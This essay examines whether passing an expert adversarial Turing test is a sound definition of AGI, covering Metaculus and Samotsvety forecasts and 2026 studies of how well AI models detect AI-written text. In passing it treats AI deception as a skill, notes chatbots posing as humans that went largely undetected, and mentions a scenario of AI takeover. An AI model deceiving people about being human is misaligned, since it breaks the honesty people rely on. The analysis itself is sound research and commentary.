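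One good reason to give the 2060 date little weight now is that the forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the tournament did not keep updating them. Another is that the participants tended to underestimate AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a Forecasting Research Institute review of 38 questions that have since resolved, found this underestimate and showed that it was largest among the superforecasters. Language models did much better than participants expected on several benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests knowledge across many academic and professional subjects.

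## Whether passing the test is a good definition of AGI

Barnett meant the Metaculus question to define AGI as well as to forecast when an AI would pass a test. In 2022 a LessWrong user had complained in a forum post that debates about when AGI will arrive are meaningless if nobody agrees what it is. The user had heard some people say that AGI would never exist, even if an AI could do everything a person can. Others said that it already existed in the form of Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Two such people might expect the same things from AI and still disagree about AGI. The user therefore listed testable definitions, including Barnett's earlier four-part one, and Barnett replied by recommending his new question instead.

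### What a pass would demonstrate

The argument for the definition is that an AI could not pass without broad knowledge, common sense, skill at deception and human-level reasoning. The judges choose the questions, so a developer can't prepare an AI for them as it could for a fixed exam. A judge might ask for a joke, then ask how changing one rule of chess would affect the game, and an hour later return to a detail of the AI's invented childhood. One clear failure can expose the AI, so it can't make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another.

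Ordinary people can also pass the test just by being themselves, but they wouldn't meet many other proposed definitions of AGI. The LessWrong post discusses defining AGI as AI that can replace people in more than half of all jobs. One commenter thought a person could do most jobs after about three weeks of training, but the post's author objected that no single person could do half the jobs in the world. By that standard, no human would have general intelligence.

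The test is easier for people than for machines because, as Kurzweil granted, an AI has to invent a human past. An AI that reasoned better than any of the judges could still fail because it lied badly. Critics have long made this complaint, and have also said the test is too easy because judges are gullible. Barnett's expert judges deal with the gullibility but make a capable AI more likely to fail for lying badly, since they know which slips to look for.

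### How Samotsvety used the definition

Samotsvety adapted the question after the AI research group Epoch AI asked for an updated AGI forecast. Samotsvety defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a "top-5%" human with access to experts. A "top-5%" human was someone who answers a range of general and specialist questions better than 95 per cent of the population. Samotsvety left out the original question's two-hour minimum and its requirement for expert judges.

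The new opponent changes what the AI has to be good at. In Barnett's test, a hard question about organic chemistry is of little use to a judge, because the confederates only have to be experts on AI and probably couldn't answer it either. A perfect answer would even look suspicious. If the confederate can ask a chemist, failing to answer would identify the AI. An AI taking Samotsvety's test therefore needs to know more and hide less of what it knows, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. However, Samotsvety's definition could count a ten-minute test with judges who knew little about AI.

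Samotsvety also counted AGI as arriving when a capable system is developed. Its forecast therefore leaves out the wait for someone to run a test and publish the result, which the Metaculus forecast includes.

Eight members submitted forecasts in January 2023. On average, they gave AGI a 31 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 63 per cent by 2050 and 81 per cent by 2100. They thought the chance would reach 50 per cent in 2041, on average. Six of the eight gave years between 2034 and 2039, and the other two answers, 2050 and 2060, raised the average.

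Epoch AI used these forecasts in a review of predictions about AGI and "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It fitted a smooth probability curve to each member's answers and combined the curves, which gave a 28 per cent chance by 2030, a median of 2043 and an 89 per cent chance by 2100. The figure for 2100 is higher than Samotsvety's own 81 per cent, probably in part because the type of curve Epoch used always approaches 100 per cent. Such a curve can't represent the view of two members who thought there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever arriving.

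Eight Epoch staff members then rated how much they trusted each of five forecasts based on human judgement. Samotsvety's forecast, which was about a Turing test, received the highest average weight, 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the Metaculus forecast of AGI. Epoch combined all five into a median date of 2045 for something much broader than passing a Turing test. It warned that the forecasts defined AGI differently, but the weights reflected only how well calibrated the staff thought the forecasters were.

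Summaries of a forecast can also give the wrong definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists Samotsvety's forecast and the 2022 forecasting tournament under the same definition as the Metaculus question on general AI. That question requires a robot, but neither of the other two did.

### Small tells and large effects

Nuño Sempere, one of the Samotsvety forecasters, thought the definition could date AGI's arrival much too late. The title of his *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* refers to a procedure for telling androids from humans in the film *Blade Runner*. He expected judges could still identify an AI by small oddities long after it had become economically important. It might have favourite phrases, write blandly, miss certain jokes, not know the latest news, or have a poor grasp of things people seldom discuss, such as shame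 and intimate fears.

His example was a picture of himself that he had edited with DALL-E 2, an early image generator, to add a white shirt under his jacket. The program was bad at teeth and hands, but he liked the picture enough to use it on his social media profiles. Similarly, an employer might be happy to use an AI accountant even if it phrased things oddly.

Results from 2026 support him on ordinary writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models single documents and asked who had written them. On more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. It mistook one of 9,687 English texts by people for AI writing.

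The models could often also tell which company's AI had written a text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including two models released after it. In explanations that resemble Sempere's list, the detectors associated OpenAI's models with hedged claims and aphorisms, and Google's with clichés and invented quotations.

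These habits have not stopped the models from becoming very capable. Opus 5.5 also named the reviewer behind 49 per cent of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, without a list of candidates or access to the web. It's hard to imagine a person doing that. Identifying reviewers is far from transforming the economy, but it shows that an AI company can remove many limitations from its models without removing their style.

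However, Desai and colleagues mostly used stories, essays, news articles and reviews, and the texts averaged about 750 words. Detection may be much harder in a chat, where a model posing as a person writes much shorter messages and tries to hide its habits. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and caught only three AI participants in 98 tests.

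AI judges also did badly in *Human or Machine?*, the study of spoken dialogue. Nine models were right 45 per cent of the time on average, and several labelled most conversations as human. But those models were older, and Desai and colleagues found that detection has improved quickly. On a smaller sample, accuracy at identifying AI prose rose from 55 per cent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

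Some of the signs that give an AI away may come from safety training, in which case a developer could remove them. In live conversations run by Zhang and colleagues, judges caught GPT-3.5 Turbo every time but sometimes missed Llama 3 70B with its safeguards off. Llama 3 70B was also the newer model, so the lack of safeguards may explain only part of the difference.

Sempere was right that AIs would keep recognisable habits even after large gains in ability. It is still unknown whether a determined attempt could hide those habits for two hours. If it could not, an AI could do most of the world's office work and still fail Barnett's test.

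### Passing without much effect

The commenter aogara raised the opposite problem under Samotsvety's post. An AI might pass the test but have little economic effect because of regulation, or because it cost more than the workers it could replace. It might also pose little danger if it had no goals of its own or lacked the means to overpower people.

This is a stronger objection to using the test to predict AI's effects than to using it to define AGI. An AI too expensive to use could still have general intelligence, just as an engineer nobody hires can still be brilliant. But most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know when their lives or jobs will change, so the distinction doesn't help them much.

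80,000 Hours criticises the Metaculus definition of general AI for not testing whether an AI can work independently over long periods or have new scientific ideas. Barnett's newer question doesn't test these abilities either, which is a more direct reason to doubt that a pass would demonstrate AGI. In two hours, a judge can ask an AI how it would manage a three-month project, but can't find out whether it would finish one.

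Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to imitate people correlated little with conventional measures of AI performance. This is also evidence against treating imitation as a measure of general ability, but it is weak because most of their tests were short tasks, such as captioning an image or associating words, which require much less reasoning than two hours with an expert would.

Aogara suggested forecasting economic growth, the risk of human disempowerment, or the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130 per cent of every previous year's. The energy measure came from another of Barnett's Metaculus questions. It covers the case where an AI takes over and the human economy collapses while the AI's own energy use soars. Sempere objected to using economic growth because GDP misses much of the value that technology creates. Wikipedia, for example, adds far less to GDP than it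 is worth to its readers.

Economic growth and energy use are easier to measure than humanness, but they change late. An energy question would resolve only after an enormous build-up of power plants and data centres, when a forecast would be of little use as a warning. A Turing test could give an earlier signal, but it is less closely connected to anything that matters economically.

### Forecasting "in spirit"

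Samotsvety had anticipated some of these problems. It conceded Sempere's point about tells in its post, so it told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" rather than literally. Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote the post, repeated this in reply to aogara.

The instruction avoids the silly result that AI runs most businesses but doesn't count as AGI because it can't read pictures made of keyboard characters. But it also means that nobody can say exactly what the 31 per cent was a forecast of. Two forecasters might both expect AI to do most office work by 2035 and the last tells to disappear in 2050. One who reads the definition literally would answer 2050, and one who reads it in spirit might answer 2035, even though they expect the same future.

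Samotsvety's members reached 50 per cent in years as far apart as 2034 and 2060. Some of that gap may come from different readings of the definition, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published numbers. The forecasts will also be difficult to score, because a member could say that an AI that passed a literal test in 2031 lacked the spirit of AGI, or that AGI had arrived by then even though no AI had passed. Aogara accepted that people might refer to an idea they couldn't define, but thought that this one would break down because AI might become dangerous and economically important at very different times.

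Barnett's literal terms avoid most of this trouble. Metaculus administrators still have to use their judgement, but they can base it on a count of judges and confederates. However, a trivial oddity may keep the question open.

### Whether AI has already passed

Well-informed people disagree about what counts as passing the Turing test, as an October 2025 argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, showed. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a lot can change in seven years. He wrote that nobody in 2018 would have believed that people would soon stop talking about the Turing test because it was "so obviously surpassed".

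Bouchard replied that AI had passed only weak versions of the test, and that even ELIZA had passed a weak enough one. A rigorous test would have no restrictions on time or subject, and competent judges would include puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that asks the solver to work out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares from a few examples. According to Bouchard, people could solve nearly all of these puzzles, while the best AI systems at the time solved fewer than 30 per cent.

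Byrnes thought this moved the goalposts. He considered a reasonable test to be one that Turing, or someone in 2010, might have had in mind, without questions chosen to exploit the weaknesses that language models turned out to have. A researcher could build an AI that passes that test with a modest amount of work and money. Bouchard pointed out that the interrogator in Turing's own paper sets a chess problem, and that the philosopher Daniel Dennett insisted in 1985 that the judge may ask anything one could ask a person.

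Barnett's terms are consistent with Bouchard's view on this point. His judges are meant to exploit the weaknesses of contemporary AI, so the difficulty of the test changes over time. A puzzle that exposes every AI one year may be useless the next. An AI that would have passed against the experts of 2022 might fail against those of 2026, who have had four more years to study how it behaves.

The two agreed that AGI did not yet exist, although Byrnes thought that AI could already pass a reasonable Turing test. *RogueAI* (2026), a paper about a detective game in which players try to detect an AI's deception, similarly notes that language models routinely pass Turing tests in casual settings but that few researchers consider this evidence of real intelligence. Passing Barnett's test would be far more impressive, but people might still look at what the AI couldn't do and decide that this test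 hadn't measured general intelligence either.

Bouchard's definition of AGI requires an AI to be at least as good as people at learning from few examples, dealing with new problems and producing original ideas, and at least as reliable. A judge could test whether an AI learns from few examples by inventing a card game and explaining it once. Reliability is much harder to test in a conversation. If an AI got one task in 1,000 wrong and a person got one in 100,000 wrong, a judge who set the AI 100 tasks would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it make a mistake. Yet the difference in error rates could determine whether a hospital or an airline would trust the AI.

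### When definitions come apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that these disputes have become harder to ignore because AI's abilities are so uneven. AI can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another, so it may meet one definition of AGI many years before the next. If it had improved smoothly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate and beyond, it would have met most definitions at about the same time, and the choice of definition would have mattered little.

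Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge for someone inside it. Today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions of AGI and falling well short of others'. Several times between April 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still expected it to take a decade or more. She advises naming the particular change one has in mind, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

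Barnett's test is specific enough to meet part of this advice, as long as people call it a Turing test. The problem arises when they call it AGI and combine it with other AGI forecasts. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, a website, combines the Metaculus question with questions that define AGI in other ways. Suppose forecasters expect AI to meet three definitions in 2027, 2030 and 2039. The average is 2032, which is not the forecast year for any of the definitions.

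A combined forecast can still make sense for someone who is unsure which definition matters. Suppose they give the three definitions weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the chances of AI meeting them by 2030 are 70, 40 and 10 per cent. The weighted average is 49 per cent, which is the chance that AI will by then have met whichever definition matters. But the weights have to reflect what the person believes, and if a website treats every question equally, the people who run it have chosen the weights for its readers.

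Agreement between the forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The dashboard includes the Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI, which has four requirements, including a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. If so, the dashboard counts opinions about Turing tests at least twice.

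A commenter on the 2022 LessWrong post proposed having the same people forecast a set of Metaculus questions that differed only in their definition of AGI. This would be more informative because any gap between the forecast dates would come from the definitions, not the forecasters.
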